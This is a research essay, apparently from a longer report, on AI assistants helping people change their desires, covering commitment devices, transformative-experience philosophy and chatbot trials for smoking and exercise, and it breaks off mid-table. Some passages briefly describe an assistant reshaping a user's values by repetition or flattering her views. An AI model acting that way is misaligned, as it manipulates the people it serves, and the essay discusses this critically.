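The best evidence about what happens when a person's latest wish always overrides earlier ones comes from HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on websites they choose. Its interventions range from showing a timer (easy) to closing the page after a countdown (hard), and the harder ones work better. In a test with 14,834 users, the median visit to Facebook lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

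Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, studied 1,240 people who had each chosen at least 200 times how hard an intervention they wanted from HabitLab, a browser extension, on their current visit to a website. At first, most chose to have one. By the 200th choice, 73% chose none, though they still had the extension installed.

In a further study of 644 users over 385 days, people who had just picked a difficulty also chose whether HabitLab should ask them again on the next visit or in the next hour, day or week. The most common combination was no intervention now and a new question on the next visit. Anyone who had given up could have chosen a week without being asked, so these users apparently expected to be stricter next time. But those who had got into the habit of choosing no intervention seldom went back to choosing one. They resemble the smoker who takes cigarettes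 one evening at a time, because each visit is worth +1 when it comes but looks like −2 in advance.

But they may not all have been weak-willed. Kovacs and colleagues point out that someone might have installed HabitLab to meet a deadline and stopped caring once it passed, or found that the interventions had stopped working and were just annoying. Some users may have liked being asked, even though the question made no measurable difference to how long they stayed on a site. The 1,240 also include only people who kept HabitLab long enough to answer 200 times, which leaves out everyone who removed it before then. We can't tell from the records whether a particular user had changed their mind or was giving in.

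Asking constantly can also drive people away. In an experiment with 1,108 HabitLab users, those asked on a quarter of their visits were about 22% less likely to drop out at any given time than those asked on every visit. If an assistant responded to each of Alice's orders with a question about her goals, she might soon stop using it.

Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) had more encouraging results in *SwitchTube*. They recruited 46 people in the US who were trying to change how they used YouTube or planned to within a month. Each participant used three versions of a substitute app for a week each. The Explore version opened with recommended videos, and the Focus version opened with a search box and hid recommendations by default. The Switch version let users move between the two whenever they liked. Participants rated the app from 1 to 7 after using it.

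| Median for the week | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Lukoff and colleagues call the Switch version an "adaptable commitment interface" and admit this sounds paradoxical, since users could abandon the commitment without penalty. They think it worked because it kept temptations off the screen at first. Many participants searched for a video in Focus mode, watched it, and only then turned the recommendations on. For Alice, the equivalent would be an assistant that never shows her burger restaurants when she asks about dinner, but orders from one if she insists.

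The evidence for free switching is weaker than the table suggests. Switch beat Focus by a statistically significant margin only on satisfaction. People also always used Switch last, after two weeks to get used to the app. And the recommendations weren't personalized, so they were probably easier to resist than YouTube's own.

An assistant can also remind a person of their earlier wish without enforcing it. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that asks people what they intend to do on their computer, watches the screen, and sends a note they can dismiss if they get off task. Twenty-two people used it for one week and a simple reminder of their intention for another. A language model estimated that they were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder. That estimate used the same method the assistant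 used to decide when to send notes, so the participants' own ratings are a useful check. They rated how well they had kept to their intentions at 4.44 on a five-point scale with the assistant and 4.23 with the reminder, a much smaller difference. They also found the assistant more disruptive than the reminder.

### When canceling costs money or takes a day

Giné, Karlan and Zinman tested a commitment contract on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank employees approached 2,000 smokers and offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account. Anyone who signed up deposited at least 50 pesos (about $1) and could add more but couldn't withdraw anything for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and if they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity. Acting on their earlier wish to quit put only their money at risk, and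 they were still free to smoke whenever they liked.

Of the 781, 83 (11%) signed. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. After a year, when no money was at stake, the researchers gave everyone they could find a surprise test. The offer had a large effect, considering that nine in ten people turned it down. Smokers who had been offered the account were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between 9% and 15%.

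Even so, 66% of those who signed failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. This is the result we would expect if naive smokers chose penalties that were too small. Clients who failed had made about 7 deposits on average, while those who passed had made about 21. But Giné and colleagues caution that people who were going to quit anyway may have felt safe depositing more. Some who failed may also have known the odds and thought an honest attempt was worth $10.

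*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared deposits with rewards in the US. It enrolled 2,538 CVS Caremark employees and their friends and relatives. Some were offered about $800 for quitting. Others were offered $650 plus the return of a $150 deposit they had to make first. Ninety percent of those offered rewards accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered deposits. So more people quit for six months when offered rewards (15.7%) than when offered deposits (10.2%), though both groups did better than those given usual care (6.0%). But among the small minority who would have accepted either offer, Halpern and colleagues estimate that deposits raised the quit rate by 13.2 percentage points more than rewards did.

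So binding yourself can work very well, but few smokers want to do it. People may be more willing when the goal is exercise. In *Investigating Rewards and Deposit Contract Financial Incentives for Physical Activity Behavior Change*, a trial of a smartphone app, 29 of the 47 people offered a deposit contract agreed to it, while all 50 people offered a reward accepted. An assistant can reasonably offer Alice a strict plan, but it shouldn't assume she wants one just because she asked for help.

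When the AI makes the offer may matter as well. *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Anderson, Horn and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that paid low-income smokers in Connecticut to quit and let some of them put their earnings at risk to help them stay off cigarettes. Of the 59 people asked before they had earned anything, 26 agreed. Of the six asked after they had earned the money, none did. Six people can't prove much, but present bias would explain the difference, since it gives money due in two months half the weight of money in hand. By the same reasoning, the AI should ask Alice how she should be able to cancel when she first asks for help, because by Friday evening she will want the loosest terms she can get.

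The screen-time experiment that Brown cites used the one-day delay on a larger scale, so any change to a limit took effect the next day. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that under this rule, the reduction in use shrank only slightly over the twelve weeks. HabitLab's users, who could cancel at once, drifted toward no intervention.

The two groups differed in other ways, so the delay may not explain this. Allcott and colleagues recruited people through advertisements and encouraged them in surveys to set limits that matched their own ideal screen time. The researchers expect that just making the limits available would have had less effect. Still, participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits, so at least some people will pay to have their own revocations delayed.

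### Does Monday's Alice have any right to decide?

An obvious objection is that Friday's Alice is the one who will eat Friday's dinner, and she knows everything Monday's Alice knew plus whatever has happened since. If her sister had told the assistant to refuse her burgers, it shouldn't obey, and it isn't clear why the instruction should carry more weight because it came from Alice herself four days earlier. People also sometimes bind themselves to terrible things, and the woman with anorexia might be delighted with an assistant that wouldn't let her take her request back.

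The reply is that Friday's Alice also decides for someone she can't consult, since Saturday's Alice will suffer if the burger is bad for her. If people had no right to decide anything for their later selves, they couldn't sign a lease, have children or get a tattoo, and eating the burger would be as hard to justify as forbidding it.

This answers the claim that Monday's Alice has no say, but it doesn't show that she should have the last word. Her wish shouldn't prevail just because it came first. A one-day delay avoids the problem, because each day Alice decides what the assistant will do tomorrow. She can't bind herself for years on Monday, or cancel the request on the spot when she is hungry on Friday. A long notice period is harder to defend, because Alice may have to wait weeks to be released from a decision whose reasons she no longer remembers.

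The objection is also less pressing for an assistant than it was for Ulysses's crew. Ulysses couldn't untie himself, but Alice can open a delivery app, and the smoker can walk to the shop. An assistant's refusal inconveniences them for a few minutes, which sometimes lets an impulse pass but seldom traps anyone. A refusal would be much more serious if the assistant controlled all of someone's money or the lock on their front door.

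When the smoker writes at eleven at night that the assistant should forget the whole thing, its response should depend on what it was doing for her. If it was sending her exercises to make cigarettes less appealing, it should stop at once. The case for changing her desire was that she wanted it changed, and now she says she doesn't. Stopping does little harm, since she can start again later. If she had also asked it to block cigarettes from her deliveries and to wait a day before lifting the block, it can keep the block in place for that day.

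If she and the assistant never discussed how she could cancel, the assistant should follow her latest wish. It might mention once that she had expected evenings like this, and ask the next morning whether she meant to cancel. If she says yes, it should leave her alone.

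## Asking to acquire a taste or a value

The man who wants to like mushrooms doesn't know what he would be getting, whereas the smoker who asks to lose her craving knows from years of smoking what she would be giving up. Mushrooms are slimy to him and taste of soil, so he can't yet tell from eating them what other people enjoy about them. He has only their enthusiasm and his own sense of missing out to go on.

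It is also harder to tell when he should give up. If the smoker quits for a month and finds life without cigarettes bleak, she can compare it with her life as a smoker, whereas the man won't know what the tenth forkful would have been like if he stops after two.

### Ten teaspoons of mushrooms

Repeatedly tasting a food often makes people like it more. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Zajonc found that people rated nonsense words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of strangers more favorably the more often they had seen them. Later studies of young children found that many came to like a vegetable better, or at least ate more of it, after tasting a little about ten times. Adults have had longer to settle into their dislikes, and repeated exposure to something truly unpleasant can make a dislike worse. So an assistant might suggest a teaspoon of finely chopped mushrooms in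 a sauce the man already loves, twice a week for five weeks, and tell him at the start that this may not work.

Other people's descriptions won't help him much. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hearing that durian fruit smells like dead rats doesn't tell you what it tastes like or how much you would value the taste. But people can still make sensible guesses. Someone who knows red and green grapes can expect a yellow one to be fairly similar, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* takes from research by Zimmerman and Ullman. If the man guesses wrong about mushrooms, he loses only ten teaspoons of sauce. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) takes a strict view of larger choices, but even it allows that a diner might rationally order an unknown food as a fun, low-stakes gamble.

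People came to like Zajonc's nonsense words through repeated exposure, though the words had no merits to discover. So if the man ends up liking mushrooms, this doesn't show that they were good all along. He needn't care, since enjoying a food is most of what makes it worth eating. The effect matters more for beliefs, because repetition also makes statements seem truer. An assistant that brought up the same creed every morning might lead a user to believe it without giving her any reason to.

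### Wanting to want a child

A thirty-six-year-old woman writes that her husband would love a child, but she doesn't feel much either way and would like help wanting one. An assistant should find out whether someone is pressing her. Suppose nobody is, and she believes her husband when he says he will be happy with either answer. Like the man with the mushrooms, she just suspects that she is missing something.

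She would naturally start by imagining life with a child and asking herself how good it would be. Paul argues that she can't choose rationally this way. By the ordinary standard of rational choice, you estimate, even if only roughly, how good and how likely each outcome would be, multiply the two, and pick the option with the highest total. But if she decides by imagining life with a child, the value of having one depends largely on what it would be like for her, and she can't know that until she has one.

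Paul compares people in the woman's position to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about color. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then, Paul says, she couldn't know whether she would find it joyous or frightening. Similarly, the woman might feel elated when her baby was born, or she might have postnatal depression. She can't put even an approximate value on having a child, so she can't begin the calculation. The same is true if she decides against a child, because she would be comparing her present life with something whose value she doesn't know.

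A more cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't solve her problem. In Paul's example, a diner in an unfamiliar Midwestern restaurant follows this rule by ordering steak to avoid a rubbery seafood dish. This makes sense because the diner has eaten steak and seafood before. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible results, but has no idea how delicious or disgusting it would be.

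Having a child, unlike tasting Vegemite, may also change what the woman cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and changes things like their core preferences and goals. After such an experience, she would judge her life by different standards from the ones she used when deciding to have a child. Her second-order desires might change too. Ashton and Franklin note that these are usually steadier than first-order ones. For example, a nearby burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they think something like a chronic illness can alter both.

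Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman argues that helping to bring up a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Sharadin argues that people can build on experiences such as losing sleep and being short of money. Arpaly blames the difficulty on our "crappy" imaginations. For example, most of us have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, though we could have worked it out.

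Paul replies to Harman that someone who learned enough from a sibling has already had the transformative experience. This makes the claim rather hard to refute, because anyone who turns out to know what parenthood is like no longer counts as a counterexample. But it suggests that an assistant should ask the woman what experience she already has with children. If she raised her brother from the age of two, she knows far more about parenthood than someone who has held a baby twice.

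Arpaly's point suggests that an assistant could also usefully supply details that haven't occurred to her. It could describe five to eight on an ordinary Tuesday evening with a toddler who has a cold, or suggest that she look after a friend's baby for a weekend. It should be more careful with statistics. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. For the same reason, "most parents are glad they did it" may be true but still mislead someone who started out indifferent, if most of those parents had longed for children.

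Paul suggests that people can choose such experiences for the sake of *revelation*, to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. An assistant could ask the woman whether she wants to find out. But curiosity is a much better reason to take up surfing than to have a child. Critics object that Paul's suggestion leaves out the child, who has a stake in being more than a way to satisfy a parent's curiosity.

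None of this gives an assistant grounds to work on her desire directly. It could probably make babies more appealing to her by sending her a photograph of one every morning. But if she then had a child because of the photographs, she would have made a decision that she can't undo, and that affects someone else, because of a desire produced by mere repetition. The assistant should instead help her look into the question and let the desire come or not.

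### Derek the poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man also named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it.

The woman wonders about acquiring a desire she lacks, while Derek has a desire that he would lose by fulfilling it. Although the later Derek has tried being a poet, his unhappiness doesn't prove the present Derek wrong, because the present Derek never expected to enjoy it.

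The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to take both into account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each past, present and future self scores the possible lives by its own values, and the person combines the scores, giving each self a weight. If she doesn't know what her future values will be, she estimates how likely each possibility is, perhaps from what happened to other people who made the same choice.

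Suppose Derek now rates the poet's life 10 and his present life 2. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out his past selves. If he became a poet, he would rate that life −4, and if he didn't, he would still rate his present life 2.

| | Score from Derek now | Score from Derek later | Total if both count equally | Total if Derek now counts for a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes a poet | 10 | −4 | 3 | −0.5 |
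| Carries on as he is | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Poetry wins if the two selves count equally, but loses if the present Derek gets a quarter of the weight. The tipping point is three-sevenths, or about 43%. In real life, nobody could be sure that he would hate being a poet. If there were an even chance that he would enjoy it and score it 8, his later self's expected score would be 2, and poetry would win by 4 to 2 even if the present Derek got only a quarter of the weight.

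Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people whose preferences must be weighed, when they are supposed to be parts of one self. Paul also doubts that the scores are comparable, since the later Derek's −4 may not be on the same scale as the present Derek's 10. Pettigrew has suggested a way of matching the scales, but whether any such method works is an open question.

Carroll and colleagues see other difficulties. It isn't clear how someone should choose the weights, and a person who chooses them again at each decision may start plans and then abandon them. It may also be impossible to separate the weights from the scores, because Derek's 10 may already include how much he minds being miserable later.

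So an assistant could fill in this table with Derek to help him see what his decision depends on, but it shouldn't pick the weights. If it gave his later self three-quarters of the weight without telling him, it would be deciding that he shouldn't be a poet.

Pettigrew has also proposed a test for nudges, which Carroll and colleagues describe. Some defenders of nudging say a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterward that it made them better off. A nudge could meet that standard by changing what people value, so Pettigrew requires them to approve of it both before and after. The mushroom plan passes if it works. Pushing Derek into poetry fails because he would regret it. An assistant can only predict whether someone will approve afterward, so it should say how unsure it is.

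Carroll and colleagues judge that pushing Derek would be undesirable and that leaving him alone is fine, though they expect some readers to disagree. Some of the training goals they examine would make an assistant push him. In their example, Derek hasn't asked for help. If he wrote "make me sit down and write", the assistant would have more reason to motivate him. It should first tell him anything it has noticed, for instance that he has dropped out of two poetry courses and described both as torture. If he still wants to try, it can help, because people may choose a hard life for something they care about. But once he says he hates it, the assistant should stop urging him on.

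### Why better information doesn't settle it

Another way to decide between the two Dereks is to ask what he would want if he were better informed. This is a common proposal in AI research, and it deals well with mistakes. If Derek thinks poets earn a good living, the assistant can correct him, and his ambition may fade.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the proposal fails when someone's values really change. A person's values may drift over the years without anyone intending it, or she may change them deliberately, or an experience may transform them. In these cases she has not corrected an error, and her new preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the old ones. An assistant that acts on whatever she wants at the moment avoids this problem but has an incentive to change her preferences.

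Some people raised without religion become devout, and some devout people leave their religion. Both groups have lived with and without religion, and they disagree about which is better. So if a woman asks an assistant to help her become a practicing Catholic, it can't tell her whether a fully informed version of her would want this.

The point is less clear for the arts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention practicing an art to appreciate it as one way people voluntarily change their values. But practice also teaches people about the art. Someone who has studied sonatas can hear a tune return in a different key, which a newcomer misses. A person can hear this and still be bored, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues seem right that coming to care about the music is a change in values, though someone learning to love music usually acquires the knowledge and the caring together.

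### Acting on a reason you only half understand

Suppose a retired bus driver of sixty-eight writes to an AI that his late wife loved Schubert, that the music all sounds the same to him, and that he would like to love it too. He can't say what is good about the music, and if he could, he would already be close to loving it.

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this sort of effort *aspiration*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who hopes to become a wine connoisseur but doesn't yet know what to look for in a sip. Callard says that such people act on "proleptic" reasons, which are provisional reasons aimed at something whose value they grasp only dimly and expect to understand better later. The bus driver has seen his wife sit in the car until a movement ended, so he has some evidence that the music is worth loving. On Callard's view, this is enough to make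 it rational for him to start, even though he doesn't know what loving Schubert is like.

Callard thinks parenthood is less of a leap than Paul suggests, because people often spend years thinking and learning about it before they decide. This describes a couple who have talked about children since they met better than it describes the woman of thirty-six, who only suspects she is missing something. Learning more about parenthood might not make her want children.

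Callard's account gives an assistant the most to do, since a learner with only a dim idea of the goal needs help reaching it. The assistant can help the bus driver while leaving him to find out for himself whether he cares about the music. It can suggest that he begin with a three-minute song before a forty-minute sonata, explain what is happening in the words, and point out where the piano imitates a galloping horse. It can also tell him what listeners have loved about a piece, which gives him something to listen for.

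If the assistant told him that the slow movement is sublime and then praised him for agreeing, it would start doing the valuing for him. He might learn to use the right adjectives, as a student learns what pleases an examiner. An assistant that tends to agree with people has the opposite fault. If he says a song is rubbish and it finds merit in that view too, it gives him no opposing view to test his own against.

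If he has started to disagree with the assistant, that is a fair sign that the taste is his own. He may decide that one famous song is sentimental, or prefer a recording that critics dislike, and be able to explain why. Someone who is only repeating the assistant's opinions couldn't do this. Talking to people who love the music, perhaps in a choir or among his wife's old friends, would also help, because they disagree with one another.

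The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that when a person's reasons leave a choice open, the person can commit herself to one option by putting her will behind it. This gives her a further reason to take that option and helps make her the kind of person for whom it is right. The view is controversial, but if it is correct, an assistant can't do this part of the change for her. If its encouraging message tips the balance, she still hasn't committed herself.

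### Stopping partway

In the third week, the bus driver says he is bored. This is weak evidence that Schubert isn't for him, because nearly everyone finds the early stages of learning dull. But the assistant can't keep replying that he hasn't learned to appreciate Schubert yet, because it could say that however long he went on, and nothing he said would count as a reason to stop.

They could agree at the start that the lessons will end after eight weeks unless he renews them. Then the assistant could ask whether he notices things he used to miss and whether he ever puts the music on without a reminder. He can answer these questions even if he doesn't love any of the music yet. If he wants to stop sooner, the assistant should stop, for the same reason it should stop the smoker's exercises. It shouldn't tell him that he has come too far to give up, since the weeks he has spent are gone either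 way.

For larger changes, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends making a smaller break with the old life and keeping a way back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Derek could write every evening for three months without leaving his job. He might find out that he hates it while he still has the job, although three months is too short for some of what poets hate, such as repeated rejection. This advice is of limited use to the woman of thirty-six, because no small step closely resembles having a child.

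Small steps also carry a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that love can change people gradually. A coffee or a first dinner transforms nobody, yet decades later the couple are very different people. In the same way, someone can take a series of easily reversed steps and end up somewhere she would have refused to go at the start, and by then she may not want to go back.

The woman who wants to become a practicing Catholic might come to believe by practicing first. Pascal advised people who couldn't believe to behave as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, and to let belief follow. An assistant can help her practice by explaining the Mass and finding a parish. It shouldn't encourage belief by hiding the arguments against it, and if she asks about those, it should answer as honestly as it would have before she started going to church.

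Before she begins, the assistant could also invite her to write down what she hopes for and what she would consider too far. If she writes in January that she never wants to become someone who avoids her gay brother, and in June mentions that she is skipping his wedding, the assistant can show her the note.

The assistant shouldn't enforce the note, though. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who feared that the fortune he was due to inherit would change him. He told his wife that if he lost his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. An assistant that took such an instruction literally would have to treat the woman in June as a stranger with no right to speak for the woman in January. But the woman in June is the one who will or won't be at the wedding, and she may have an explanation that has nothing to do with the Church. If she reads the note and is horrified, the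 assistant can help her write to her brother.

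## What chatbots have achieved for people who want to change a habit

Most people who ask an assistant for help with a habit want a simpler change than a new faith or a love of Schubert. For smokers who have already decided to quit, the evidence suggests that talking to a chatbot helps a little. It is much less clear whether it makes them want cigarettes less, because most studies counted who was still smoking and few measured how much people wanted to smoke.

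### Four chatbots for smokers

*Chatting your way to quitting* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2025) tested Roby, a chatbot from Tilburg University that holds one session with people before they quit smoking and four weekly sessions afterward. Its developers wrote most of its lines to keep it from giving inaccurate or harmful advice. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) tested BeFreeBot, which people could text for advice while they also received automated messages about quitting. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* (Liu, Calle and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to deliver a single counseling session. The largest study, *Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement* (Perski and colleagues, 2019), compared people who were offered a chatbot inside the Smoke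 Free app with people who had only the app.

| Chatbot | Participants | Compared with | Length | Result, as reported by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roby | 102 adults in the Netherlands who wanted to quit within two weeks | Nothing | Five sessions over about five weeks | 18.6% had not smoked since their quit date, and 37.3% had not smoked in the past week |
| BeFreeBot | 23 US smokers | Nothing | Four weeks | 30% had not smoked in the past week |
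| Aipaca | 29 US smokers | Nothing | One half-hour conversation | Knowledge, confidence and readiness to quit rose |
| Smoke Free | 57,214 app users | The app without the chatbot | One month | 15.8% were not smoking, compared with 7.1% |

He and colleagues counted anyone who stopped responding as a smoker, a cautious choice given that 44 of the 102 participants didn't finish. Of the 58 who did, 38 had gone a week without smoking. But more than half of the participants didn't smoke every day before the study, and someone who smokes mainly at parties may go a week without cigarettes simply because there was no party. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many would have quit anyway.

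Results from uncontrolled studies also vary widely. In *WhatsApp-Based Coaching Program to Support Smoking and Vaping Cessation Among Young People*, only 6 of the 108 people who answered the follow-up survey had gone 30 days without cigarettes or vapes. That is a stricter measure than a week without cigarettes, and the program helped people cut down as well as quit.

It is even harder to tell what BeFreeBot contributed. Seven of the 23 participants never texted it, and the automated messages came from a program modeled on ones that roughly double people's chances of quitting. Participants also didn't have to want to quit. Abroms and colleagues recruited smokers who were willing to review health messages and gave them a $20 gift card for the first survey. Participants had to set a quit date within the week, but Monday was filled in by default, so someone who kept that date hadn't necessarily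 asked for help.

The Smoke Free chatbot appears to have more than doubled the quit rate, but mostly because people offered it were about twice as likely to answer the one-month survey. When everyone who didn't answer is counted as a smoker, the quit rate is 15.8% for people offered the chatbot and 7.1% for the others. Among the 6,111 people who answered, 79.5% of those offered the chatbot said they weren't smoking, compared with 73.3% of the others. These figures imply that about 20% of people offered the chatbot answered (15.8 ÷ 79.5), compared with about 10% of the others (7.1 ÷ 73.3). People with the chatbot may have answered more often because they had quit and were pleased about it, or because the chatbot had kept them opening the app.

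Self-reports are another weakness. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults* reports a randomized trial of Smart-T, a phone program that tries to offer support when people need it. After 26 weeks, 129 participants across the trial said they hadn't smoked for a week, but tests confirmed this for only about 60. The confirmed rate was still higher for Smart-T users, at 16.4%, than for people using another app, QuitGuide, at 10.0%. Nobody tested the smokers in the table above, so some of their results are probably too high.

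Liu and colleagues cite a better estimate from a meta-analysis of five randomized trials with 58,796 participants. People offered a chatbot or similar program were 1.29 times as likely as the others to be off cigarettes at six months (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.46). If 10 in 100 smokers would quit without a chatbot, about 13 would quit with one. That is a worthwhile gain for something so cheap, though it is weak evidence about newer systems, since much of this research predates ChatGPT.

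The main randomized evidence on a language-model chatbot for smokers comes from a pilot of QuitBot, developed by Bricker and colleagues. QuitBot is largely structured but uses a language model to answer open questions. According to *Data Augmentation Supporting a Conversational Agent Designed for Smoking Cessation Support Groups* (2025), 63% of those who completed the QuitBot program had gone 30 days without smoking, compared with 38.5% of a control group using the National Cancer Institute's text-message service. Counting only people who finish tends to make a program look more effective than it is, because people who relapse often drop out.

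A full-scale trial, *An Innovative Conversational Agent (Quitbot) for Smoking Cessation*, enrolled 1,647 people, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists it as completed. *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population* describes a plan to check abstinence with laboratory tests at 3, 6 and 12 months, which should make the trial much more informative than the pilot. The results do not seem to be out yet, as *Same Question, Different Answers*, an October 2026 paper on the smoking advice that six language models give, still cites the pilot.

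### Smoking less and wanting to smoke less

Quitting would satisfy a smoker who asked for help to stop smoking, but not necessarily the smoker who wrote that she wants to stop *craving* cigarettes. Only a few chatbot studies have measured craving.

He and colleagues asked people once a week how much of the time they had felt the urge to smoke that day. The average score was 2.59 before the quit date, 2.47 a week after it, and 2.25, 1.97 and 2.00 over the next three weeks. This drop is encouraging, but nicotine withdrawal eases over the same weeks with or without a chatbot. The people who dropped out may also have been the ones with the strongest cravings, and statistical methods that adjust for missing answers can only partly correct for that.

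The question also measures how often the urge comes, which is different from how appealing a cigarette would be. A woman who has been too busy all day to think about smoking may still want a cigarette after dinner as much as she ever did.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes* summarizes a study by Masaki and colleagues in which 76% of participants were continuously abstinent from smoking at 12 weeks and 58% at a year. Craving scores fell by an average of 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the changes followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the participants craved tobacco as much as before or more. So some people probably quit without wanting cigarettes any less.

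Aipaca's main results concern a different desire, the wish to quit. Participants felt readier to quit after half an hour with a chatbot that advised them to quit and helped them write a plan and set a date. Some of that may have been politeness or a passing mood, and Liu and colleagues did not follow them long enough to find out. But even a lasting increase in readiness wouldn't mean that their craving for cigarettes had weakened.

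Researchers rarely treat desire as a separate outcome. Yousefi, Naye and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction*, sorted the outcomes of 22 studies into three groups: how well the program ran, what people knew, thought and did, and how healthy they were. None of these groups is specifically for craving or enjoyment. This is reasonable for public health, because a cigarette does the same damage however much the smoker wanted it, but it leaves out the result a person wants when they ask to change a desire.

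### What the chatbots get people to do

Most of these programs teach techniques that counselors have used for decades, such as planning for triggers. Psychologists call a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that" an *implementation intention*. If the smoker always lights up with her first coffee, she might decide that when the coffee is ready, she will take it to her desk instead of the back step. The plan is meant to spare her from deciding while she wants a cigarette. Roby's second week is devoted to this, with role-playing exercises about risky situations.

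Roby also teaches people to treat a craving as a wave to ride out for 15 minutes, and suggests things to do in the meantime. People using the program that came with BeFreeBot could text "CRAVE" for immediate help. A counselor who sees someone once a week can't offer help during each craving, so this may be where a chatbot can add the most.

Self-monitoring means keeping a record of what you do, such as a count of cigarettes or a list of completed workouts. People can also change the cues around them by throwing out the ashtray or leaving their running shoes by the door.

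These techniques mostly target behavior and surroundings. The woman drinking coffee at her desk may still wish she were on the back step. Roby's final session comes closer to working on desire, by asking people to imagine life without smoking and think about its benefits. Waiting out a craving is meant to get someone through the next fifteen minutes. If the craving fades after months of this, that may be a welcome side effect.

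Medicine may be the most direct help for the smoker who wants her craving gone. Nicotine patches, nicotine gum and the prescription drug varenicline all ease cravings. In *Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines*, Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) put 12 common questions about quitting to three chatbots built on 2024 versions of ChatGPT. Only 52.7% of the answers suggested nicotine replacement, 14.1% mentioned other prescription drugs, and 44.4% gave any advice on handling cravings. Newer models or better instructions may well improve these results. BeFreeBot, a later chatbot from the same research group, suggested medication to 14 of the 16 people who texted it.

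### Exercise with and without a bee

Bloom is an iPhone app for people who want to be more active, with a coaching chatbot that appears as a bee named Beebo. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) recruited 54 Apple Watch owners who weren't very active and were at least thinking about exercising more. For four weeks, 26 of them used the full app. The other 28 used a version without a language model, which had weekly plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew as they completed workouts.

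Both groups became much more active. Participants walked an average of 1,680 more steps a day than in the previous three months, and the share getting the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 36% to 72%. Beebo made no detectable difference to these gains. If anything, the people without Beebo gained more at first and then slipped back faster, but the study was too small to establish either. When the researchers asked what had kept them going, people in both groups mostly mentioned the plans, the reminders and the garden. They were also paid $126 to $250 to take part, which may have helped.

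Someone who wants to like exercise would care more about enjoyment than about steps. Jörke and colleagues report that people who had Beebo enjoyed exercise more, and one participant went from thinking "working out sucks" to looking forward to it. This finding rests mainly on interviews. On a five-point survey scale of exercise enjoyment, the average rose by 0.3 with Beebo and 0.2 without. The researchers didn't test such differences for statistical significance, and a gap of 0.1 in a group this size could easily be chance.

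Beebo may have had more effect on people's opinion of the activity they already did. Their belief that this activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with Beebo and 0.8 points without it. One participant realized that digging holes in the garden counted as exercise. A realization like that could make someone feel better about how active they are without making them want to exercise more.

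Other research is more favorable to chatbots. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship* summarizes a 36-person pilot trial by Oh and colleagues in which people with a chatbot were more active than a control group. With samples this small, the two results don't really conflict.

### Better plans and weaker intentions

Helping someone plan can also weaken their desire to reach the goal. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots. Each chatbot helped people set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning to program, in one session of 10 to 15 minutes. The simplest explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then left people to write their own. The most elaborate used a language model to guide them through each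 step, suggest examples, and ask follow-up questions if a goal had no date or a plan was vague.

| Average score | Simplest chatbot | Most elaborate chatbot |
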